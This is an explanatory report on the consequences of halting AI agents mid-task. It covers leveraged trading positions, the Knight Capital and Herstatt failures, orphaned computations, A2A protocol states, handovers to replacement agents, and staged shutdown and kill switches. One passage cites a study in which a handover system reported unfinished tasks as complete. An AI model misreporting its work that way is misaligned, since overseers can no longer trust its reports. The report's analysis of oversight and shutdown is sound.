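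Fines paid by other companies may replace much of the missing money. In September 2025, a court approved a judgment against Synapse that included a $1 penalty, which allowed the CFPB to compensate the customers from a pool of penalties collected in all its cases. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page records an allocation of $46,248,291 on 28 November 2025, which would cover between 51% and 77% of the agency's estimate of the shortfall.

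Mikula could not find out how the CFPB arrived at that amount. It is close to the $46 million gap in the early filings, but also nearly all of the $47.3 million the fund had available at the end of September, according to the CFPB (2026). If the agency allocated what it had, some customers may never get back everything they lost.

By May 2026, two years after the freeze, the CFPB had not started taking claims, according to the *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) from the DFPI, the state's financial regulator. In the earlier CFPB cases Mikula analyzed, the first payment came an average of 682 days after the final judgment. At that pace, Synapse's customers would get theirs in late July 2027, though Mikula thinks the quick allocation could shorten the wait. Customers are also suing the banks. In a March 2026 filing listed in Law360's *Margul et al v. Evolve Bank & Trust et al*, one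 of the banks, AMG National Trust, argued that it had no obligations to people who weren't its customers.

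## Open trading positions

The workshop's escrow holds $2,000 at 14:00 and will still hold $2,000 at 18:00, but its $50,000 copper position gains or loses money whenever the price moves. Leaving the position alone is therefore a choice to stay exposed to copper. The agent might have made the same choice, but it could have changed course later. The position also has no refund deadline. A futures contract has a last trading day, but it then settles at the current copper price, and some contracts require the holder to take delivery of the metal.

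The risk grows with the length of the halt. Suppose copper trades 23 hours a day and moves by up to 1.5% on about two days in three, with each day's move independent of the last. The typical move then grows with the square root of the time:

| Halt | Typical move, up or down | Gain or loss on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 78-minute outage | 0.36% | $178 |
| Outage of 9 hours 42 minutes | 0.97% | $487 |
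| 19-day loss of a model (about 12 trading days) | 5.2% | $2,598 |

The 1.5% figure is invented, and real markets have more extreme days than this simple market model allows. Even so, doing nothing is clearly much less risky during a short outage than after an AI model is withdrawn.

### Orders, positions and half-completed hedges

A halted trading agent can leave three things behind. One is an unexecuted order, which is an offer to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. Cancelling it is usually free, but until someone does, the halted agent can still acquire new positions. If the workshop's agent had left an order to buy more copper at 2% below the 14:00 price, bad news could push the price below that level and fill the order while copper was falling.

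An agent holds an open position once its order has been filled. Nobody can cancel the position, and closing it takes a second trade in the opposite direction at the current market price.

A hedge is a position that offsets some other risk, so it has two parts. If only one part is in place, for example because the agent halted between the two trades, cancelling an unexecuted order is no longer harmless, because that order might have completed the hedge.

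### When the broker closes the position

The workshop deposited $5,000 of margin, or 10% of the position. Suppose its broker also sets a maintenance margin, a minimum below which the deposit may not fall, at 5% of the position's current value. If the price falls by a fraction x, the position is worth 50,000(1 − x) and the deposit has shrunk to 5,000 − 50,000x. The deposit reaches the minimum when

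5,000 − 50,000x = 0.05 × 50,000(1 − x)

This gives x = 2,500 / 47,500, or about 5.3%.

| Fall in price | Position value | Deposit left | Deposit as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | $5,000 | 10.0% |
| 1% | $49,500 | $4,500 | 9.1% |
| 3% | $48,500 | $3,500 | 7.2% |
| 5.26% | $47,368 | $2,368 | 5.0% |
| 10% | $45,000 | $0 | 0% |

Futures exchanges often set the minimum as a fixed sum per contract instead. If that came to $2,500 here, the limit would be a fall of exactly 5%.

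If the collateral in a trading account falls below the required minimum, the broker will normally ask for more money and close the position if none arrives. Some trading platforms close it automatically. A halted agent can't answer the request, and after a payment freeze the manager may not be able to pay either. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that withdrawing access to payment systems could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'" for AI agents. Using this switch on an agent that trades with leverage could set off a forced sale.

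The forced sale would cost the workshop $2,632 plus trading costs. If copper recovered the next morning, the workshop would not benefit because its position would already be closed. A sudden fall would be worse. If the market reopened 12% lower after a weekend, the workshop would lose $6,000, which is $1,000 more than its deposit, and would owe the broker the difference.

With the 1.5% daily moves assumed above, the chance of a forced close is negligible in a 78-minute outage and about 30% over 12 trading days.

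### When the purchase behind a hedge falls through

Suppose the workshop bought the futures because it had promised a customer copper parts at a fixed price, and planned to buy $50,000 of metal next month to make them. If copper becomes dearer, the futures gain what the metal costs extra:

| Change in copper price | Cost of the metal | Futures | Total if the purchase goes ahead | Result if it does not |
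|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 4% | $52,000 | Gain of $2,000 | $50,000 | Gain of $2,000 |
| Down 4% | $48,000 | Loss of $2,000 | $50,000 | Loss of $2,000 |

If the customer cancels while the agent is halted, the workshop no longer needs the metal but still has the futures, which have turned from protection into a bet on copper. The broker's statement would not show this change. A running agent would have reason to sell the futures as soon as it read the cancellation. A manager who takes over needs to know what the position was for, so the agent should record the reason and the related purchase when it opens the position.

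The workshop also loses money if copper falls 5.3%, forcing its futures position to close, and then returns to its original price. It still has to pay $50,000 for the metal, and the $2,632 it lost on the futures brings its total cost to $52,632, even though the price rise it feared never happened.

### What a kill switch cancels

Exchanges and trading firms already have ways to stop automated trading quickly, but these deal mainly with orders. Under cancel-on-disconnect, an exchange monitors its connection to a trader's software and cancels the trader's unexecuted orders if the connection drops. Exchanges differ in which orders they cancel. Cancel-on-disconnect would probably work in a host outage. In a model outage, the software on the host could keep the connection alive, in which case the exchange would not cancel the orders.

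EU law also requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order, which would help if several agents shared an account. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, describes the same duty in its guidance *Kill functionality* (2017). A workshop is not an investment firm, so any such duty would fall on its broker.

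A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to cancel its open orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and can't do so itself, or after a suspension. An exchange must also be able to cancel completed trades when its own trading system malfunctions, but an outage at a trader's model provider wouldn't qualify.

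If someone used all these powers at 14:00, the workshop would still have its $50,000 of copper futures, and the position might be less protected than before. A stop order is an instruction to the broker or exchange to sell if the price falls to a set level. It remains unexecuted until then, so a switch that cancels every unexecuted order could remove it. Article 12 covers "any or all" orders, so a firm could design a switch that leaves protective orders in place.

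### What Knight Capital had left to sell

The positions that remain after a stop can be very large. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how Knight Capital lost control of its order-routing software on 1 August 2012.

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program that was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the code that kept count. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old program there too.

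When the trading stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The short position meant that Knight had sold shares it would have to buy back.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, reported that traders were astonished nobody had stopped the program within a minute or two. An earlier stop would have left Knight with far smaller positions, but it would still have needed further trades to dispose of them. People briefed on the matter told the reporters that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount.

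Knight first put its loss at $440 million, about 6.6% of the combined $6.65 billion in long and short positions. Knight Capital (2012) later reported $461.1 million, including related costs, which fits the SEC's figure of more than $460 million. Because the long and short positions were nearly equal, a general rise or fall in the market would have changed their combined value little. Much of the loss probably came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the firm appears to have lost money by selling overvalued shares back at lower prices.

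The New York Stock Exchange cancelled few of Knight's trades. The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) reported that the exchange reviewed 140 trades and cancelled six. These may be numbers of stocks rather than trades, since Silver-Greenberg and colleagues put the irregular trading at about 140 stocks. After a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent out faulty options orders in 2013, exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the resulting trades under their rules on clearly erroneous prices, according to the SEC. The workshop could not expect the same help, because its agent bought copper deliberately and at the going price.

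Knight needed outside money within days. In a filing reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), it acknowledged "substantial doubt" about whether it could have stayed in business. Investors provided $400 million in return for preferred shares convertible into about 73% of Knight's common stock.

### Herstatt and the missing dollars

An exchange of currencies can also stop halfway, after one side has paid. In June 1974, the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank with a large foreign-exchange business. Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk* recounts that they closed it at 3:30 p.m. in Frankfurt, when local markets had closed but New York's were still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and did not receive the dollars they were waiting for in New York.

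The trouble spread beyond those banks. On 18 July, the Bank of England's governor approved a plan to let it be known, "delicately", that the Bank would consider helping UK banks that had difficulties in the foreign-exchange markets. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Bank Underground, 2015) describes this episode and the eventual remedy, payment-versus-payment settlement through CLS Bank.

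Payment-versus-payment makes each payment conditional on the other. Suppose the workshop exchanges €46,000 for $50,000 with another firm. Both pay through a settlement institution, which completes the exchange only if it has both amounts. If the other firm's agent halts before paying, the workshop keeps its €46,000. The settlement institution acts like the coordinator in two-phase commit, but it controls the money on both sides, so it doesn't have to wait for two separate banks to carry out its decision.

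The workshop still needs its $50,000. If the dollar has risen 3% against the euro in the meantime, that now costs €47,380, or €1,380 more than planned. Payment-versus-payment removes the risk of losing the whole €46,000, but not this smaller exchange-rate risk.

PostTrade 360's *Herstatt risk is no old hat half a century on* credits payment-versus-payment with drastically reducing settlement failures, though the method took decades to become widespread. Central Banking reports a Bank for International Settlements estimate that more than $1.4 trillion of currency trades a day face Herstatt risk, and that only about a third of transactions use payment-versus-payment to eliminate it fully.

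### Arrangements for an unattended position

A standing stop order is the simplest protection the workshop's agent could have set up. It works without the agent, provided the broker or exchange holds it rather than the agent's own host. A stop at 3% below the 14:00 price would limit the loss to about $1,500 if the sale went through at that price. But once triggered, a stop order sells at whatever price is available, so if the market reopened 8% lower, the workshop would lose about $4,000. A brief dip could also trigger the sale just before the price recovered.

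Stop orders can become orphaned too. Suppose the manager sells the futures by phone at 14:30 and forgets to cancel the stop order. If the price later falls 3%, the stop order sells another $50,000 of copper futures, leaving the workshop with a short position that nobody intended. Some brokers offer orders that can only reduce an existing position, which avoids this.

Automatic flattening goes further by having a separate program close every position if the agent fails to check in for a set time. Like a recovery program for bookings, it needs its own host and permission to act. The waiting time is hard to choose. If selling the copper position and buying it back each cost 0.1%, a one-hour timer would cost the workshop $100 in a 78-minute outage. The price move it avoided would typically be under $180 and could have been a gain or a loss. In a stoppage of several weeks, $100 would be small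 compared with the likely price move.

Flattening also doesn't distinguish hedges from speculative positions. If the workshop still has to buy $50,000 of metal, selling the futures exposes it to the price increases they had protected it against. The program could skip positions the agent had marked as hedges, but it would then need to check that the purchases they covered were still planned.

Only a person or another firm can easily make that judgement. The manager could phone the broker, which already has the records and the power to trade. Large automated trading firms have a similar backstop in the banks that serve them, which Jackson (2026) discusses in *Frenemies at the gates*, a Bank of England speech. These banks can act as clearing members, which stand behind a trading firm's positions at the clearing house. Another firm can also buy the positions outright, as Goldman Sachs bought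 Knight's, and sell them gradually. It will expect a discount for taking the risk, especially if it knows the seller is in a hurry.

#### A second job to close the position

On a blockchain, the original agreement could include the exit. In the forum thread on ERC-8183, a standard by Crapis and colleagues, the participant who proposed linked jobs argued that a single job suits an investment strategy poorly because opening the position is only half the work. In the first linked job, the provider would open a position within the client's limits on risk, trading venue and target return. In the second, either the evaluator would check whether the position met those terms, or the provider would close it and settle up.

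Under the proposal, the closing job keeps the opening job's client, provider and evaluator, and can start only after the opening job reaches the required stage. Each opening job can have only one active closing job at a time, which would help prevent a replacement agent from selling the same position twice. Keeping the same provider is a weakness in a halt, because nobody else could take on the closing job if that provider stopped. It would be safer to agree on a named substitute when the opening job is created. Nobody in the thread adopted the proposal.

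### If every agent sells at once

If automatic flattening became standard, an outage at a large model provider could start the same timer for thousands of agents, and their programs would begin selling within minutes of one another. If 10,000 workshops each held $50,000 of copper futures, they would have $500 million to sell. The falling price could push other holders, including firms that had never used an agent, below their maintenance margins and force them to sell too. Standing stop orders could have a similar effect if many agents set them at the same level.

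The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, provides recent evidence for the general mechanism, although its example didn't involve AI agents. Market intelligence cited in the report suggests that hedge funds reducing their borrowing contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. Those funds followed similar strategies in several countries, but the effect on UK government bonds was limited.

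Agents running on the same model may well have chosen similar positions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined how markets might behave when many agents respond to similar information. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, has warned that trading agents could also threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). If some of the halted agents had been the usual buyers, the rest would be selling into a market with fewer buyers.

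Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a market-wide stop in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026 (Breeden, 2026). She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this "could change quickly". The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She said the three institutions could use this work to explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. They could also consider whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals.

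Breeden posed a question for research and did not propose a rule or discuss what would happen to open positions. A market-wide stop would prevent the rush to sell, but it would also prevent the workshop's manager from closing the copper position by hand. When trading resumed, the price could jump past a stop order or the maintenance limit.

Less drastic measures could spread out the selling. Flattening programs could wait for a random time or sell in small amounts over several hours, though firms would stay exposed to price changes for longer. A broker could also match customers who needed to sell copper with those who needed to buy it back, so that fewer orders reached the market. This would help little if nearly all the halted agents were on the same side. Handing positions to people avoids a synchronised sale only if those people don't all panic, and a small firm may have nobody available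 who knows how to trade futures.

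## Tasks shared by several agents

The workshop's freight slot involves three other agents, the haulier's and two that are waiting to use it. They keep working after 14:00 because nobody has told them that the workshop's agent has stopped. Programmers had a similar problem decades ago, when one computer crashed while others were still working for it. They called the leftover work an orphan.

### Work that outlives its caller

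A remote procedure call lets a program on one computer run code on another and wait for the result. If computer A calls B, B calls C to do part of the work, and B then crashes, C carries on although nobody is waiting for its answer. If A tries again through another computer, C may end up doing the same job twice. *Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) defines an orphan as a remote call with an ancestor (a call further up the chain) on a crashed computer. The orphan in this sense is the running work, whereas an orphaned commitment is something that work has set up with an outside party.

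A coordinator agent that divides a job among sub-agents can also leave orphans. For example, a manufacturer's coordinator might have three sub-agents buying spare parts online, each on its own host and spending $200 an hour. If the coordinator's host goes down for 78 minutes, the sub-agents will spend another $780 before it returns, perhaps on parts the coordinator would have told them to skip. Nelson describes three remedies.

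Extermination kills the orphans when the crashed computer restarts. Each computer keeps a list of the computers it has called and those that have called it, in storage that survives a crash. After restarting, it sends a kill order to every computer it had called, and they pass the order down the chain. It also notifies its callers of the crash. The manufacturer's coordinator would stop all three sub-agents this way at 15:18. But if one of them had delegated work to a fourth and then gone offline, the coordinator could not find out about the fourth, which would keep spending.

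Tracing the chain is even harder when it crosses several firms. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest giving each running agent an ID that could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Existing login tokens can't do this because each is tied to a single service.

Expiration gives every call a time limit, and any further calls made on its behalf inherit that limit. Each computer kills overdue work without contacting the others, so this works even if part of the network is down, although the computers' clocks must roughly agree. With a 30-minute limit, the three sub-agents could spend at most $300 after the halt, or $600 if their hosts checked for overdue work only every 30 minutes. A limit that is too short kills useful work, so Nelson prefers a long one as a backup to extermination. In a variant by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, the caller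 can extend the limit on request, much as a lease can be renewed.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents' permissions. An agent can use only unexpired permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has. The software component that makes these decisions applied the rule correctly in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system on live agents.

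Reincarnation is a fallback for when extermination fails and the computers' clocks are not synchronized. The computer that couldn't finish the extermination declares a new epoch, and every message carries its sender's epoch number. A computer that receives a higher number than its own kills all the work it is doing for others and refuses calls from the old epoch. In Nelson's example of eight computers and 11 calls, this kills all 11, although five were not orphans. A gentler version first checks whether each caller is still there and spares those five, but the checks can spread through the whole network. The manufacturer could use reincarnation on its own hosts, but outside suppliers would be unlikely to agree to drop other customers' work because one customer's agent had crashed.

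All three remedies turn any orders the sub-agents have already placed into orphaned commitments. It would be safer to stop a sub-agent from buying anything new but let it keep managing its existing orders.

Nelson also considers letting orphans finish so that the restarted caller can adopt them and collect their results. The caller would have to save its state before every call, which Nelson judged too slow for calls that could take less than a thousandth of a second. This objection is much weaker for agents. In *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific literature, each stage's call to the language model took 9 to 25 seconds, so saving a record first would add little time.

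Nelson never implemented the orphan algorithms. AgentR includes a simple modern check that runs before each model call. If its database shows that the user has deleted the project, AgentR stops without spending anything. No orphans occurred in its development data, so there is little evidence yet that the check works.

### Telling a dead agent from a slow one

Before anyone can clean up after a halted agent, they have to know that it has halted. Detection can be quick within one system. In *CORAL* (2026), a manager program starts and monitors each agent's process. It detects within five seconds that a process has ended and restarts the agent with the latest results.

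An agent at another firm sees only the messages it receives, so it may not know why they stop. Nelson points out that a remote program can appear to have failed because it crashed or because the network broke. A silent agent may also be working on a long answer or waiting for a person to approve something.

Systems usually detect halted agents with timeouts, which limit how long to wait for a reply, and heartbeats, short messages that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is running. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) uses heartbeats to detect crashed agents and timeouts to detect agents that have stalled while writing an answer. All the agents in that system work on the same question, so the group can continue without one as long as enough remain. A detection error matters little there, but it can be serious when only one agent was going to do the job.

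Both detectors can be wrong. An agent's host could keep sending heartbeats throughout a model outage, and a network fault could block the heartbeats of an agent that was working normally.

Acting too early can duplicate work, and acting too late can leave it undone. Suppose a factory has hired another firm's agent to arrange a delivery for $900, and the agent stops replying. A replacement would also charge $900, which would be wasted if the original agent came back and did the job as well. If nobody arranges the delivery, the factory loses $1,500. Let p be the probability that the original agent returns in time. Hiring a replacement wastes 900p on average, and waiting costs 1,500(1 − p), so the factory should hire one if

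p < 1,500 / (1,500 + 900) = 62.5%

The factory cannot easily estimate p, because the agent goes silent in both a short outage and a long suspension. A status page would help only if the factory knew which provider the agent depended on.

### The freight slot, hour by hour

Suppose the slot is on a lorry that will bring the workshop's copper from the supplier the next morning. One of the waiting agents works for a packing firm, which will crate the copper. The other works for a labour agency, which will send two people to unload it. Nobody at the workshop notices the halt that afternoon.

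| Time | What happens | Money lost if the delivery falls through |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The workshop's agent halts. The haulier's agent is still holding the slot | $0 |
| 14:30 | The packing firm's agent checks that the slot is still on hold and buys crates cut to size for $600 | $600 |
| 15:00 | The labour agency's agent asks the workshop's agent to confirm the unloading time and gets no reply | $600 |
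| 16:00 | The hold ends. The haulier's agent gives the slot to another customer and notifies the workshop's agent | $600 |
| 16:10 | The labour agency's agent asks the haulier's agent about the slot, learns that it has gone and cancels the two workers, at a cost of $80 | $680 |
| 16:40 | The packing firm's agent hears about the cancellation and tries to return the crates, but their seller refuses | $680 |

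Each agent acts sensibly on the information it has. The haulier's agent sends its notice to the one agent that can't pass it on, and may have no information about the other two.

The haulier's cancellation also forces the labour agency to find the two workers another job and the supplier to store the uncollected copper. If the manager books another lorry at 17:00, someone then has to hire the workers again. These steps compensate for earlier compensations, and each can bring a fee.

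A single rebooking might have avoided all this. If the manager had found a later lorry at 16:05 for an extra $150, the packing firm could have used its crates and the workers could have kept their job. Telling the partners that the delivery was delayed would therefore have been cheaper than letting each of them conclude that it was cancelled.

To warn the manager before 16:00, the haulier would need to know whose agent it was dealing with. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a person or company that can answer for them. A trusted intermediary could hold the contact details and release them only when needed, to protect privacy.

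The packing firm could also have asked for a $600 deposit in escrow before buying the crates, which would have remained there after the agent was halted. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment depends on changing the agent's model so that it will keep its word, the user can escape the commitment by shutting the agent down.

#### Four accurate records

By 17:00, the parties may disagree about who called off the delivery, because each has an accurate record of only part of the afternoon. The haulier's records show a hold that expired because the customer never confirmed. The packing firm has an order from the workshop that nobody withdrew. The labour agency has a cancellation caused by the haulier. The workshop's log still lists a slot and two willing partners.

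Timing could add to the confusion. If the workshop's agent had sent a confirmation just before halting, its clock might have read 15:59:58 when the message left and the haulier's 16:00:01 when it arrived. Even one firm's log can be hard to follow. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a developer's report that events from agents running in parallel can get mixed together.

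A record of what each step depended on would help more than a list of events. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that most software for coordinating agents tracks which task follows which, but not the information each task reads and changes. In its example, coding agents all complete their tasks, yet the combined program fails, partly because one agent has overwritten another's changes. If the workshop's partners had recorded that the crates and the workers both depended on the slot, software could have warned both agents at 16:00. The paper also suggests that outside systems should let agents stage a change, check it and reverse it if necessary. The haulier's hold works rather like this, but the seller of the made-to-measure crates offers nothing similar.

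### What the A2A protocol can report

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says these agents can cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This protects trade secrets, but it means that when an agent stops responding, its partner can't inspect it to find out what is wrong.

Under A2A, a client agent sends a task to a remote agent, which does the work and reports its progress. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, based on information checked in August 2026, lists nine task states in version 1.0 of the protocol. The state descriptions on Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference page show which ones are final.

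| State | Meaning | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | No |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | No |
| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | No |
| Auth required | The remote agent is waiting for credentials | No |
| Completed | The task succeeded | Yes |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Yes |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | Yes |
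| Rejected | The remote agent declined the task | Yes |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | Not stated |

None of these means "halted by my provider", and A2A has no other standard message for it. If the haulier's agent lost its host, the workshop's agent would see connection errors, and the last state it had received might still be "working". If only the haulier's model failed, the software on its host could report a problem, but "working" would be misleading and "failed" would end a task that the agent might be able to resume in an hour. The software could add a plain-text explanation, but the partner's software might not be able to act on it. A non-final "suspended" state, with an expected time of return if known, would fill the gap.

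The states also describe only the agent doing the work. In the example, the workshop's agent is the client and the haulier's agent is the remote agent. When the workshop's agent halts, the haulier's task could stay at "input required" until 16:00, with no sign that the client has halted.

Cancelling a task also doesn't guarantee that the work stops. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a client should expect no further updates after cancelling a task, if the remote agent supports cancellation. In the version of A2A described in Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, a reply of "canceled" acknowledges the request but doesn't prove that the worker has stopped. A manager who cancelled the packing job at 14:29 could therefore receive that reply, hear nothing more and still end up with $600 of crates.

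A2A is more useful for finding out which tasks are still open. A client can list its tasks with a partner and look up any one of them. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* explains that a client can also subscribe to updates on a task that has not ended. A replacement agent could use these functions if it knew which partners to ask, they accepted its credentials, and its software was compatible with theirs. For example, a partner that supports only version 1.0 of A2A will refuse a request that doesn't state its version, because such a request counts as version 0.3.

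### Handing a task to another agent

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. The paper says existing methods can't handle unexpected failures robustly. A halt is an especially difficult case because the agent that knows most about the task can't take part in the handover. Its replacement needs a usable record of the commitments, authority to act on them, and some protection against the old agent restarting and acting on them too.

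#### A record that someone else can use

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much a record helps an agent take over another's unfinished work. They interrupted coding agents at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had other agents take over. Some successors got only the files, while others also got the first agent's full log, a free-form summary or a note with fixed fields.

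Giving the successor the full log cut the median number of steps by 57–59% compared with giving it only the files, while the shorter notes cut it by 20–46%. The full log also raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the successor's model. The notes raised that share by a statistically significant amount with only one of the three models, but a typical opening prompt had about 10,000 characters with the structured note, compared with 87,000 with the full log.

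Good records probably matter even more for outside commitments. A coding agent without notes can still inspect the files and rerun the tests, but the workshop's replacement agent has no folder containing every partner's records, so it may never discover a packing order that nobody wrote down. At a minimum, the record should name every partner, as Nelson's stored lists do, and give each commitment's current state and deadline.

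The record should also separate what is finished from what still has to be done. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again pays the invoice twice, while one that sees the payment and reports the task complete leaves the receipt unsent.

The software first draws up a fixed list of what the successor must preserve and what it must complete. The successor then submits a plan for all the remaining work. Before letting the successor change anything, the software checks that the plan covers every open obligation and repeats nothing. It accepts the task as complete only when it has receipts from the live system.

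Deng and colleagues tested this on five sets of simulated tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini starting the work and the stronger GPT-5.5 taking over. The average score was 58.9% when GPT-5.5 simply took over, 62.1% when it had the list, and 70.8% with the full system. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking the whole plan in advance.

In an audit, the list included only 62 of the 68 changes that the successor still had to make. Later checks caught four of the six omissions, but the other two led the system to report unfinished tasks as complete. These handovers were also planned, and the first model's history was available. After a sudden halt, the record may be missing its last few entries, which are the most likely to concern a payment or booking that may not have gone through.

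#### Authority to act

Knowing about a commitment doesn't give an agent permission to change it. Zhang builds this distinction into software for running agents, where a record can show why an earlier action was allowed but can never authorise a new one. The workshop's replacement agent might have a complete copy of the log and still be unable to confirm the slot, because the haulier's agent has no reason to trust the replacement.

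The workshop should authorize the replacement agent directly. If the replacement's authority came from the halted agent, as a sub-agent's would under Tallam's scheme, the replacement could lose it when someone revoked the halted agent's permissions. The manager could give the replacement its own credentials, limited to the four open matters, and tell each partner about the change. This would not settle whether the workshop is legally bound by what the replacement then agrees to.

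#### Two agents at once

Suppose the manager starts a replacement agent at 16:30, which books a new lorry for the copper. At 19:24 the old agent comes back online, reads in its log that the delivery has no confirmed lorry, and books another. The workshop now has two lorries booked for one delivery, even though both agents followed the same instructions correctly.

Programmers often prevent such conflicts by ensuring that simultaneous work has the same result as if the programs had run one after another, a property called serializability. *CoAgent* (2026) describes current systems that keep agents from interfering with each other by running one agent at a time, giving each its own part of the data, or letting each work on a separate copy and merging the copies later. Separate copies won't help with freight, because a booking takes effect only in the haulier's system. The workshop should therefore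 let only one agent manage the delivery at any time.

One way to enforce this would be to adapt Nelson's epoch numbers. The old agent would attach the number 1 to every request, and the replacement would use 2. Once the haulier's system had received a request marked 2 from the workshop, it would refuse any marked 1, including those sent before the halt that arrived late. The number would have to come from the workshop's records, since an agent that chose its own could pick a higher one.

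This works only if every partner checks the numbers. The main task functions in A2A also don't include a way to transfer a task to a new client. A cruder method is to revoke the old agent's credentials before starting the replacement. The workshop should also keep the old agent from restarting automatically, in case the manager forgot to revoke its access to one of the partners.

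## Stopping in stages, and when to stop at once

An outage gives an agent no warning, but many halts are deliberate, as when a manager replaces an agent or a provider retires its model. Whoever decides to halt the agent can also choose how it stops. A few minutes spent closing commitments or handing them over could have prevented most of the workshop's problems that afternoon.

### Thirty seconds to finish

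Server programs have long had an orderly way to stop, called graceful shutdown. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, does it in four steps:

1. It stops sending the program new requests.
2. It sends the program a termination signal.
3. It waits for a grace period, 30 seconds by default, while the program finishes its current requests and saves its data.
4. It forces anything still running to stop.

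The first two steps happen at almost the same time, so a few new requests can arrive after the signal. Developers often add a short pause before the signal to let these through, but the pause uses part of the grace period.

Thirty seconds is plenty for a program that serves web pages but tight for an agent. In AgentR, the literature-review system, a single call to the model took 9 to 25 seconds, so the grace period would cover one to three calls. The supplier might need more than thirty seconds to answer a question about the $12,000. Developers can set a longer period, but Kubernetes checks only whether the process has ended. If the workshop's agent exited two seconds after the signal, Kubernetes would record a clean stop even if $50,000 of copper futures were still open.

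Durable execution helps when a halt comes without warning. Software such as Temporal saves the result of each completed step outside the process that runs the task. If the host fails, another machine runs the task's code from the beginning, but it takes the results of completed steps from the saved history instead of repeating them, so the workshop doesn't buy its copper twice. The history can include the model's earlier replies, so the new machine doesn't have to query the model again and risk getting a different plan. Timers also survive, so if the agent had set a reminder to confirm the freight slot at 15:45, it would still go off.

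A step can still run twice if the host fails after the step takes effect but before saving the result, so developers combine durable execution with idempotency keys. The task also can't get past its next decision while the model is unavailable. Because the software resumes interrupted work automatically, anyone who stops an agent on purpose has to cancel the saved task as well as the process.

### Braking before cutting the power

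Engineers who design factory machines have a more precise vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The right-hand column below applies them to agents by analogy.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts is off immediately | End the process and revoke the credentials at once |
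| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | Wind down the open commitments, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials working |

Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest choice. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for a long time without power, but a powered motor can brake it in seconds. The standard therefore lets designers use category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, depending on their risk assessment. It doesn't allow category 2, because the power has to go off in the end. By the same reasoning, pausing a dangerous agent while its credentials still work would not be enough.

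The analogy is imperfect because an agent's wind-down may depend on the same model whose behaviour caused the alarm, whereas a brake usually works whatever the reason for stopping the machine.

Machine designers aim for a safe state, in which a system can be left unattended without growing harm. A saw is in a safe state when it is stationary with the power off, but a plane in flight must land first. An agent with open commitments is more like the plane. It reaches a safe state once it can make no new commitments and each existing one has ended, has a new person or agent in charge of it, or will expire with acceptable consequences.

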